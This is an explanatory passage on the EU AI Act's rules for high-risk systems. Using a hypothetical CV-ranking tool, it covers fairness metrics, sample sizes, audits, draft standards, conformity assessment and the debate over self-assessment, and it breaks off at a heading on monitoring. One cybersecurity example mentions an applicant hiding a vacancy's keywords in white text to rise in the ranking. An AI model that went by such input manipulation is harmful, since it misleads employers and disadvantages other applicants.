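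According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also limit feedback loops that reinforce bias.

Neither Article 10 nor Article 15 names a metric or a pass mark, though Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 10 also does not require a comparison of the system's output by group. This matters because good data do not guarantee fair output. A tool trained on a balanced set of applications could still rank older people too low if its designers chose to reward recent training courses.

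*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, concludes that robustness and cybersecurity both demand resilience against disruptions to performance. The disruptions have different causes and need different tests. The ranking tool has a robustness problem if it misreads a badly scanned CV, and a cybersecurity problem if an applicant gets to the top by hiding the vacancy's keywords in white text.

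### The main metrics

In the formulas below, "selected" means that the ranking tool shortlists an applicant for interview. This cutoff is stricter than the one in the risk file, where the vendor counted people ranked so low that nobody read their applications.

- *Selection-rate difference* = selection rate of group A − selection rate of group B, where the selection rate is the number selected divided by the number of applicants. Zero means equal rates.
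- *Selection-rate ratio* = lower selection rate ÷ higher selection rate. One means equal rates.
- *Equal error rates* require two figures to match across groups. The false negative rate is qualified applicants rejected ÷ all qualified applicants. The false positive rate is unqualified applicants selected ÷ all unqualified applicants.
- *Calibration error* = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |q_b − c_b|. The tester sorts N applicants into bands by the tool's score. In each band b, n_b is the number of applicants, q_b the share who are qualified and c_b the average score.
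- *Accuracy loss under changed conditions* = accuracy on ordinary inputs − accuracy on shifted or corrupted inputs, where accuracy is correct answers ÷ all answers. Shifted inputs come from a different population or period, and corrupted inputs contain noise or damage.

Suppose the tool gives 500 applicants an average score of 20%, 300 an average of 50% and 200 an average of 90%, and that 25%, 50% and 75% of these groups are qualified. The overall average score of 43% nearly matches the 42.5% of applicants who are qualified, but the calibration error is 5.5 points. Most of the error comes from the top group, where the scores are 15 points too high and the city is most likely to rely on them.

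### Why fairness metrics conflict

The next table shows an invented test on 400 younger applicants and 400 applicants over 55. Experienced recruiters have already judged who is qualified.

| | Younger | Over 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Qualified | 200 | 140 |
| Qualified and selected | 100 | 70 |
| Unqualified and selected | 20 | 26 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 24% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 50% |
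| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 83% | 73% |

The table supports three different descriptions of the tool, all of them correct. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but its selection rate is 6 percentage points lower for older applicants. The last row suggests that the tool selects older applicants too readily, since a larger share of those it selects are unqualified.

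The vendor cannot fix this with a better algorithm alone. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, then:

selection rate = *p* × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate

If both error rates are the same in two groups but *p* differs, the selection rates must also differ, unless the tool selects qualified and unqualified people equally often, which would make it useless. To reach a 30% selection rate for older applicants, the tool would have to select 24 more of them. If all 24 were qualified, the false negative rate for older applicants would drop to 33%, compared with 50% for younger ones. If all 24 were unqualified, the false positive rate for older applicants would rise to 19%. Any mixture would change at least one of the two rates. A deployer told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that ten metrics could give ten results, which is a practical problem but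 also follows from the mathematics.

Error rates take applicants' qualifications into account, but they depend on the recruiters' judgement that only 140 older applicants were qualified. Suppose the recruiters had wrongly rated another 60 as unqualified, and the tool selected 6 of them. The true false negative rate for older applicants would then be 62%, but the test would miss the gap between the groups because it relied on the recruiters' biased judgements. Selection rates are a good first check because they don't depend on who was judged qualified. A difference in selection rates doesn't show that the tool is unfair, but it gives the auditor reason to find out why the groups differ and whether the judgements behind the error rates are sound.

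### How many applicants a test needs

A test on a sample gives only an estimate of the gap that the tool would produce among all applicants. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two selection rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ applicants, is:

(*r*₁ − *r*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*r*₁(1 − *r*₁)/*n*₁ + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)/*n*₂]

If the auditor repeated the test many times on new random samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. The table applies the formula to the invented test and to a test with four times as many applicants and the same selection rates.

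| | 400 per group | 1,600 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | 6 points | 6 points |
| 95% interval | −0.1 to 12.1 points | 2.9 to 9.1 points |
| Is there a gap at all? | Not established | Yes |
| Is it at most 2 points? | Unclear | No |
| Is it at most 5 points? | Unclear | Unclear |
| Is it at most 10 points? | Unclear | Yes |

With 400 per group, the auditor can say that the test did not establish a difference, but not that the tool treats the groups equally, because the same data are compatible with a 12-point gap. A vendor might well describe this result as "no statistically significant bias", which is true but easy to misread as proof of equal treatment.

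With 1,600 applicants per group, a gap this large is unlikely to arise by chance. The auditor can conclude that the tool selects older applicants less often, probably by between 3 and 9 percentage points. The test does not show what causes the gap or whether it is unlawful. If the vendor had set a limit within that range, the test would also not show whether the gap exceeds it.

The sample size needed also depends on the metric. The selection-rate ratio is 0.8 in both tests. Under a rule of thumb that US regulators introduced in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The AI Act has no equivalent. The 95% interval for the ratio is about 0.64 to 1.01 in the small test and 0.71 to 0.90 in the large one, so even 1,600 applicants per group are too few to tell whether the tool's ratio is above or below 0.8.

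Comparing error rates requires even larger samples, because the false negative rate uses only qualified applicants. In the small test, this rate was exactly 50% in both groups, but with only 200 and 140 qualified applicants, the interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +11 percentage points. The equal rates are therefore very weak evidence that the system rejects qualified applicants equally often in both groups.

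Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many applicants. To measure the 6-point gap to within 1 point either way, the vendor would need about 15,000 people in each group. It could find that many older applicants by pooling applications from several cities, but would struggle to find that many people with a rare disability. Comparing many groups creates the opposite problem, because some gaps will appear by chance. If a vendor makes 20 comparisons and the tool treats people alike in all of them, about one will still show a gap.

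If "no significant gap" counts as a pass, a vendor has a reason to test few people. An auditor can remove that incentive by fixing the sample size in advance and requiring the whole confidence interval for the gap to lie below the limit. An unclear result then counts as not yet passed, which seems right because the Act requires the provider to demonstrate compliance. However, a small vendor with a fair tool could fail for lack of data.

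### Accuracy when conditions change

Suppose the ranking tool agrees with the recruiters on 85% of 1,000 ordinary applications. Its accuracy falls to 84% when the vendor adds typing errors to those applications, and to 72% when the vendor prints them and scans them back in. On 1,000 applications from another city, its accuracy is 78%.

If the vendor had required at least 80% under every condition, the tool would have passed on typing errors and failed on scans and on the other city. The result for scans is easier to interpret because only the format changed, whereas in the other city the applicants, the vacancies and the recruiters who judged them all differed. A robustness failure can also become a fairness problem. If older applicants send in scanned CVs more often, the 13-point loss affects them more, and a test for age bias on clean files would miss it.

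Auditors have to judge whether such results support the vendor's claims about its product. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (October 2026), Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues compiled 43 requirements that a method for such audits should cover. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies, coded the passages relevant to audits and merged overlapping points. In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners and researchers rated each requirement on a five-point scale and could add comments.

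The comments led to a 44th requirement, on models, data and services that come from other companies. The final list has 16 categories in three groups:

| Group | Categories | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Standards and governance; engagement; robustness definition; knowledge and skills | 16 |
| Functional | Data; model; output; workflow integration; human-in-the-loop; evaluation; monitoring; communication | 23 |
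| Quality | Efficiency; adaptability; accessibility; configurability | 5 |

Under the list, an audit should state who chose and paid the auditor, whether the auditor helped to build or run the system, and which relationships could influence the conclusion. The auditor does not have to be external. External auditors are more separate from the company, but internal ones may know the system better. Of the respondents, 76% agreed that audits should include an independent review and 4% disagreed. Disclosure alone is a fairly weak safeguard, though, because the city would know that the vendor had paid for a favourable report, but not whether a different auditor would have written a less favourable one.

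Owotogbe and colleagues want each audit to have acceptance criteria that define what is measured, under which conditions, and what result is acceptable. Technical, legal and domain experts should help set these criteria during planning. Similar claims should face the same rules, but thresholds should fit the field of use. Both are possible if, for example, all hiring tools share one set of criteria and medical devices share another. Their list contains no thresholds, and they advise standards bodies against prescribing a single test, metric or threshold for everyone. They would standardise the evidence and the reporting instead.

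Overall, 81% of ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", and no requirement got less than 72%. High agreement was likely, though, because the survey asked whether audits *should* do sensible things without mentioning any drawbacks. The sample was also young and fairly inexperienced, with 57% of respondents aged 18 to 24 and only a third having taken part in robustness audits or assessments. Of the 1,720 people invited, 143 replied, and 17% of respondents came from Europe. Nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow the list find more faults. The list is useful for spotting what an audit plan leaves out, but the survey provides little evidence about which items matter most.

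The written comments are more informative than the percentages. Some respondents warned against overburdening low-risk systems or repeating tests after every minor change. Others objected to treating a countermeasure as proof of robustness. For example, if the vendor adds software that cleans up scanned CVs, the auditor should still rerun the scan test.

### What different levels of access reveal

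The conclusion also depends on what the auditor may examine. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access, which an audit can combine.

| Access | What an auditor of the ranking tool can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black box") | Submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the graduation year; measure selection rates on a new sample | Why the ranks differ; who was in the training data |
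| Data, code and documents ("outside the box") | Check how many older applicants the data include; repeat the vendor's calculations; read its internal test results | How the tool responds to cases that the vendor never tried |
| Model internals ("white box") | Trace which features drive a score; search systematically for inputs that cause errors | What recruiters do with the ranking |

An auditor can learn a lot about a CV-ranking tool by querying it, without seeing any code. If the tool regularly ranks a CV lower after the auditor changes only the graduation year, that is good evidence that the year affects the ranking. But comparing pairs of CVs that differ in one detail can miss bias that depends on a whole career, such as a penalty for long service with one employer. The auditor needs real applications or the training data to find that kind of bias.

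Access to a model's internals helps most with finding the cause of a known fault. It does not replace other kinds of access, partly because methods that explain a model's output can be unstable or misleading. Owotogbe and colleagues say auditors should not treat such explanations as proof of the cause.

Sometimes the vendor cannot grant full access, for instance when its tool runs on another company's language model. Under Article 25, as amended in 2026, the vendor and its supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The article does not entitle the vendor's auditor to the same access. Auditors who lack access should state in their report which conclusions they cannot draw as a result. An auditor who can only query the tool could report, for example, that it passed the paired-CV test, but not that its training data were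 representative.

### Sensitive data for bias tests

The tester has to know each person's group to compare selection rates. Age and sex are ordinary personal data in EU law, so the age test only has to meet the normal data protection rules. Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are special categories, which organisations may process only on narrow grounds.

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act gave a legal ground for processing sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only to providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment replaced that paragraph with a wider rule in Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Union explained in the recitals that deployers' actions can also cause bias, and that tools outside the high-risk category can also shut people out of public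 services. For those newly covered, the rule permits this processing but does not require them to test for bias.

The data use must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the tester applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
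- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The tester deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The processing records explain why the use was strictly necessary.

In January 2026, while the amendment was still being negotiated, the EU's two data protection bodies recommended keeping the strict necessity test and clearly defining the scope, the National Law Review reported. The final text keeps the test and applies the same safeguards to everyone it covers. Article 4a belongs to a chapter that already applies, so the vendor can prepare its bias tests now instead of waiting until December 2027.

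Two of the conditions make auditing harder. If no other party may see the data, the vendor apparently cannot give applicants' ethnic origin to an outside auditor. The auditor could write the test and have the vendor's staff run it, but would have to trust the input data. Under the deletion rule, the individual records may be gone by the time an authority wants to check the result. The vendor should therefore keep anonymous totals and sample sizes for each group, so that others can at least recalculate the intervals.

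The first condition also needs interpretation. Paired CVs with names typical of different ethnic groups are synthetic data. They can show whether a name alone changes the rank, but not what happens to real applicants, whose education and careers also differ. That seems a sound argument for using real data, but no standard specifies how much the vendor must prove. Davenport, the convenor of the European working group concerned, explained in the 2025 slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* that the group had left the old Article 10(5) alone because it was a conditional permission, not a requirement, and because the committee lacked both precedents and expertise for standardising phrases such as "strictly necessary".

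### The draft standards

European standards could eventually supply some of the missing metrics. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC set a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for the delayed AI standards and asked for a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. In September 2026, Portail Qualité still listed the bias and cybersecurity standards as under development.

The data standard, prEN 18284, will define metrics for how representative, relevant, complete and correct a data set is, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*. Davenport's outline of the June 2025 version refers to the cybersecurity standard for poisoned data and to the bias standard for removing bias, so a vendor that follows the data standard may also need the other two.

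The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is further along, with a draft published in June 2026. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, says the standard provides objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a security goal. Some vendors may not need the standard. The 2026 amendment treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and satisfies certain conditions in that law.

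The bias standard, prEN 18283, matters most for the age gap and seems to be further behind. DIN's project page, *Artificial Intelligence*, listed no published draft in August 2026. The standard's scope covers bias in data and bias from the algorithm's design, so it should reach beyond Article 10. But the scope, as given in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", which the vendor and the city write, not the applicants. If the final standard keeps that definition, it may give the vendor a way to measure a 6-point gap but let the vendor decide whether 6 points is bias.

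## Conformity assessment and the standards behind it

The missing standards affect the choice of metrics and, for some systems, whether the provider may assess its own product or has to pay a notified body to do it. Article 43 offers two procedures for this conformity assessment, internal control (Annex VI) and assessment by a notified body (Annex VII). Both cover the provider's quality management system and the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The 2026 amendment left the two annexes unchanged and mainly revised the rules for regulated products.

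### Internal control

The vendor of the ranking tool will use internal control. Under Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), it has to make three checks:

1. *Quality management.* The vendor verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. *Technical documentation.* It examines the file on the tool to judge whether the tool meets the requirements.
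3. *Consistency.* It verifies that the way it designed and developed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after release, match the file.

If the file contains no error rates for older applicants, the second check should expose that gap. If the file describes tests on applications from five cities but the staff used applications from only two, the third check should catch the difference.

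The vendor signs its own declaration of conformity. It submits nothing to anyone at this stage and receives no certificate. The declaration has no expiry date, but a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Annex VI does not require new tests, or that the person making the checks be independent of the people who built the tool, so the lead developer could make all three checks. A careful vendor would still assign them to someone whose bonus does not depend on the release date.

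### Assessment by a notified body

The other procedure is much longer. The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes two applications, one about the company and one about the product, followed by continuing supervision:

1. *Application on the company.* The provider submits the documentation of its quality management system, a list of the AI systems it covers and the technical file for each. It also declares that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one.
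2. *Decision on the company.* The notified body judges whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and gives its reasons.
3. *Application on the product.* The provider submits the technical file of the system it wants to sell.
4. *Examination.* The notified body studies the file and can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself.
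5. *Decision on the product.* If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate" with its conclusions and any conditions. If not, it refuses and explains why in detail.
6. *Surveillance.* The notified body audits the quality management system periodically and gives the provider a report. It can visit the premises where the provider develops its systems, and it can test certified systems again.

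A notified body can get the training and test data more easily than the trained model. It gets the data where they are relevant and necessary, through a remote connection if appropriate. It gets the model, including its parameters, only on a reasoned request and after every other reasonable means of checking has failed. This order makes sense for most faults, since a tester can find, for example, a gap between age groups from the outputs, but it could slow down a search for hidden causes.

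The rules on data also appear to conflict. A provider that tests a face-reading system for racial bias may need photographs labelled by race, which are sensitive data. Annex VII gives the notified body access to test data, but the new Article 4a forbids other parties from accessing sensitive data used for bias testing. Neither provision specifies which takes precedence, and a notified body that cannot see the labels cannot fully repeat the bias test.

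A refusal can be expensive. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again, rather than just add a warning to the manual.

Certificates last at most five years for AI systems covered by Annex I and four years for those listed in Annex III, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. The notified body can extend them after a re-assessment, each time up to the same limit, and providers can appeal against its decisions.

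### Who has to use which procedure

The table follows the amended Article 43.

| System | Procedure | Do standards affect who assesses it? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | Internal control | No |
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1), if the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Internal control or a notified body, as the provider prefers | Yes |
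| Biometrics, if these are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body | Yes |
| Regulated products (Annex I, Section A), such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Yes, if that law lets manufacturers who follow standards avoid an outside check |
| Systems that fall under both Annex I, Section A and Annex III | As for regulated products | As for regulated products |

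Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are inadequate. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council listed them among the tools that were late.

The biometric uses are remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition, so the art installation that reads viewers' faces belongs in this group. Its developers assessed it themselves with the Fraunhofer catalogue, which is not a harmonised standard. They would need a notified body to sell it after December 2027 if the necessary standards were still missing. If the Commission has accepted a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body only for the restricted part.

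The only existing harmonised standard probably does not change this, because it covers the quality management system under Article 17, whereas the choice in Article 43 depends on standards for Articles 8 to 15. A provider of biometric systems could follow the existing standard fully and still be unable to choose internal control.

The vendor of a hiring tool, by contrast, assesses itself whether or not any standard exists. The biometrics rule seems to assume that an outsider should judge a product when there is no agreed standard for it. That reasoning applies equally to a tool that ranks 40,000 job applicants a year, but the Act does not extend it to hiring tools. While the standards are missing, the vendor has the least guidance on what is sufficient, and nobody outside the company checks its assessment before the sale.

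According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body when a provider uses the Annex VII procedure for a biometric system intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions. In these cases, the provider cannot choose its notified body.

### Regulated products

A manufacturer of a medical device with high-risk AI goes through the usual medical device procedure, and the assessor checks the AI requirements as part of it. The 2026 amendment added the quality management system and its surveillance to this check. The European Parliament and Council call this a technical correction. Manufacturers can build the AI elements into their existing quality system, but auditors have to cover an extra subject.

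Some product laws let a manufacturer who follows harmonised standards skip assessment by a notified body. For a product with high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only by also applying standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The amendment clarifies that adding an AI safety component does not by itself force a manufacturer to use a notified body. But manufacturers of products with high-risk AI cannot use the exemption until the AI standards exist, so the delay creates extra work for notified bodies.

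By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also adopt delegated acts that limit the AI Act's requirements where a product law already protects people equally well. If it meets that deadline, manufacturers will know at least a year before the rules apply to them which requirements they must meet.

### How many notified bodies there are

It is unclear how many notified bodies the member states have designated under the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council gave no figure in the 2026 amendment, but they said one reason for the amendment was that national conformity assessment frameworks were late.

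The total number of bodies would in any case be a poor measure of capacity, because each body may assess only the types of system for which it has been approved. The amendment's new Annex XIV has 22 codes for these types: eleven for product laws, three for biometric uses and eight for technologies, such as generative AI or systems that process text. A body approved for emotion recognition only in images and video could assess the art installation but not a call-centre product that detects anger in a caller's voice. A provider needs to know how many bodies are approved for all the codes that apply to its system.

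Under the amendment, bodies already approved under a product law may temporarily assess the AI in those products if the authority has checked their independence and competence in AI. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The recitals describe this temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. If that reading is right, the power ends about six months before the high-risk rules for products begin in August 2028, and a body whose application is still pending at that point could not do the first compulsory assessments. A manufacturer would do well to ask its usual notified body now whether it has applied.

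Biometrics has no such arrangement, because no older product law exists under which bodies could have qualified. Its rules also start eight months earlier. If standards and notified bodies are both late, providers of biometric systems will be legally required to use an outside assessor when none is available.

The provider applies to the Commission instead in the few cases where a system supervised by the AI Office needs an outside assessment. One example is an emotion recogniser that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission passes the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider pays that body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the task if the body does it badly. The body therefore has a reason to satisfy the Commission as well as the provider.

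### Quality management and EN 18286

Whichever procedure applies, the assessment covers the quality management system. The ranking tool vendor's written procedures might state who may approve a new version, which tests it must pass first, and how a complaint from the city reaches the developers. Without such procedures, nobody can tell whether last year's test results apply to the version on sale today.

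EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, covers Article 17. According to *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, the public draft of October 2025 turned the article into controls over governance, documentation and the product's life cycle that organisations can implement and audit. The finished standard was on sale by the end of July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite and not specific to any sector.

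Publication by the standards bodies gave providers no legal benefit until the EU's Official Journal referenced the standard, because the presumption of conformity depends on that reference. The reference came with a Commission decision in October. Providers have been able to rely on the standard for this presumption since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

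CMS explains that, under the draft, the presumption applies only if a provider follows the standard's mandatory clauses, and it covers only the legal requirements listed in the standard's Annex ZA. The European consumer organisation ANEC, which took part in the drafting from the beginning, expects stronger safeguards against unsafe and unfair AI. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC points out that the standard also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity.

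However, a management standard can address these subjects only through procedures. It can require the vendor to have a method for setting accuracy limits and to keep records of using it. EN 18286 leaves questions about the product, such as whether a gap of 4 percentage points between age groups is too large, to the vendor and to the standards still in preparation.

The amendment lets all small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked enterprises meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way, which only microenterprises could do before. The Commission still has to write guidelines on which parts these are. Meanwhile, Spanish vendors can consult AESIA's *Quality management system guideline*, in which the national AI supervisor goes through the elements of Article 17 one by one.

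### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Many companies hold or are considering a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Some also have one for ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) compares both standards with Article 17. The table adds examples from the ranking tool.

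| Article 17 requires | At the ranking tool's vendor | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compliance strategy, including conformity assessment | A decision on who makes the Annex VI checks, and when | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | No release before the test for age bias | General rules for making products | Requirements for the process; the company selects the controls |
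| Data management | Records of which cities' applications trained the tool | No equivalent | Controls that the company selects |
| Post-market monitoring | Error rates collected from customers | No equivalent | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | A named person who informs the authority | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | A procedure for answering their requests | No equivalent | No equivalent |

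The most important difference is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company select its own controls, while Article 17 of the AI Act sets a fixed list for providers of high-risk systems. The standard has to be flexible because it is meant for any organisation that works with AI, including those that only use it. Two companies with the same certificate may therefore have chosen different controls, and neither set has to match the Article 17 list.

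A simpler legal reason is that only standards referenced in the Official Journal create a presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 EN 18286 was the only AI Act standard referenced there. Even a perfect quality management system would cover only Article 17, so the vendor would still have to show that the ranking tool itself meets Articles 8 to 15.

BSI sells certification and has an interest in companies wanting more than one standard, but anyone with copies of the standards can check its comparison. BSI presents EN 18286 as an addition to ISO/IEC 42001, not a replacement. A vendor that already manages its data under ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse much of that work. If such a vendor tells the city that its certificate proves compliance with the AI Act, the city should ask for the declaration of conformity and the test results.

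### The standards still to come

In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver the AI standards by April 2025. After the bodies missed that deadline, the Commission updated its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed. According to the European Parliament, every standard except EN 18286 was still under development in October 2026.

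The next table combines the list by Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, with later news on the drafts.

| Standard | Subject | Main articles | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft released for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of data sets | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In development; no published draft in August 2026 |
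| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft published in June 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Referenced in the Official Journal in October 2026 |

More specialised standards will support these, for example on evaluating language processing and computer vision. The risk management standard (expected in March 2027) and the bias standard will probably miss the standards bodies' end-of-2026 target.

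The most relevant of these to the dispute over self-assessment is prEN 18285. VDE, a German electrotechnical association that also certifies products, says the standard will set out the phases of an assessment, the types of evidence needed for each requirement, and the roles of provider and assessor. VDE presents it as a way for notified bodies to apply Annex VII consistently. A list of required evidence would be at least as useful to the ranking tool's vendor, which has no assessor to point out missing evidence.

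Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission must request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and the law covering their products together. These new standards should build on the finished AI standards, so they will have to wait, because most of the AI standards are not finished yet.

### Who writes the standards

Most companies will probably follow the harmonised standards, even though they are voluntary. In the Weizenbaum Institute position paper *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Act leaves too much to private governance. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. The drafting committees consist largely of experts from companies that can afford to send them, while civil society groups often have only observer status. The Act does call for balanced representation,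 but Berendt and colleagues consider the wording non-binding. The Commission also requested the standards before the Act was in force, when these rules did not yet apply.

Who sits on a standards committee matters more for AI than for most products. A committee setting the required strength of a ladder mainly needs engineers, but deciding how a vendor may justify unequal error rates is a choice about discrimination, and engineering knowledge alone does not qualify anyone to make it.

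The committees' work was also hard for outsiders to follow. When Nannini and colleagues mapped the drafts in early 2026, only the quality management draft was public. The others were confidential, so the paper could describe their scope but not their clauses. A small vendor without a committee seat couldn't see those clauses either, while its larger competitors could already prepare.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, examined these concerns after a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory. In a letter of April 2026, she asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies and how it would handle requests for documents. Her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), finds no maladministration. It concludes that the Commission had taken concrete steps to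 hold the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. The Ombudsman nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions.

The result of the Ombudsman's inquiry weakens the claim that private bodies write the rules unsupervised. The history of EN 18286 also weakens it, since an earlier draft failed to win approval and a consumer organisation helped shape the text. But the Ombudsman examined the Commission's conduct, not the fairness of the standards, and the suggestions are not binding. If the committees keep their minutes confidential, applicants will be able to read the rule on bias but not find out which alternatives the committee rejected or who opposed them.

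### The dispute over self-assessment

Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, were among the first to analyse the Act as a system of audits. The Commission's proposal hardly used the word "audit", but they defined it broadly, as a structured process that checks past or present behaviour against relevant principles, rules or norms. By that definition, the proposal outlined a Europe-wide auditing system. They thought it was a good starting point but listed seven aspects that needed amendment or clarification. Above all, they wanted verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts, and stronger institutional safeguards for assessments that providers carry out themselves.

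They asked three questions of any audit: what it examines, by which measure, and who has which role. Five years later, Annex VI clearly specifies what an audit of the ranking tool examines. The vendor still supplies most of the measures itself, because the standards that should contain them are unfinished, and it also has every role. Both of the main criticisms therefore still apply to the amended law.

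Berendt and colleagues go further and consider self-certification incompatible with independent oversight in fields such as employment, education and migration. They make five recommendations:

- mandatory independent audits by third parties
- audits in which affected communities take part
- repeated audits over a system's lifetime
- accessible ways for people to enforce their rights
- a stronger role for civil society and researchers in standard-setting

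Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that could gain business from mandatory audits. That is a reason to look for support from other sources, though it does not make the argument wrong.

Nannini and colleagues studied AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement, and they count agents that screen CVs among the high-risk uses. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Under internal control, the provider's own staff would have to fail such an agent, even though their company would lose the sale.

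The first argument for self-assessment is that there are too few auditors. If, to use invented figures, 2,000 systems for uses such as hiring and education needed an outside assessment, and 20 notified bodies could each complete 30 a year, clearing the backlog would take more than three years. Useful products would be delayed, or assessors would rush their work. Software also changes often, and an outside assessor would have to review every change that could affect compliance. The fees would be hardest on small providers, who already find compliance expensive.

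Defenders of internal control can add that the vendor knows its tool better than any outside assessor and is still accountable for it. The vendor signs a legal declaration, and a market surveillance authority can later demand the file and impose fines. Outside assessment doesn't guarantee quality either, because the vendor usually chooses and pays the assessor. And until a standard sets how accurate a hiring tool must be, a notified body would have to judge the vendor's thresholds without an agreed benchmark. Mandatory audits by private companies would also leave much of the oversight in private hands, which the Weizenbaum paper objects to in standard-setting.

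These are good reasons not to require a full Annex VII assessment for every listed system in December 2027, but weaker reasons never to require one. Auditors are scarce partly because the law creates little demand for them, and later enforcement works only if the authorities have enough staff to examine the files. A rejected applicant who never learns their rank is unlikely to complain, so the authority may never have a reason to examine the file on the system that ranked them.

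Article 43 already lets the Commission extend the notified body procedure, "or parts thereof", to the other Annex III uses by delegated act. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It could start with one part of the procedure for one kind of system. For example, a notified body could repeat the bias tests on hiring tools sold to large employers and leave the rest of the file to the vendor. This would take far less time than a full assessment and would check the part where the vendor's judgement is most open to doubt.

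The Commission has no good evidence yet on how well internal control works, because no provider has had to use it. Market surveillance authorities could start collecting some in 2028 by repeating the three checks on a random sample of self-assessed systems and publishing how often they disagree with the provider. If they agreed in nearly every case, critics would have to explain what an outside audit would add, but if a third of the files failed, cost and speed would be weak arguments for internal control.

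## Monitoring and incident reporting after release

A conformity assessment describes a system as it was when the provider signed the declaration. Afterwards the vendor may retrain the ranking tool, the city may use it for new kinds of jobs, and applicants may learn which words raise their score. The AI Act therefore requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after release (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73). Some changes also require a new conformity assessment.

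### The monitoring plan

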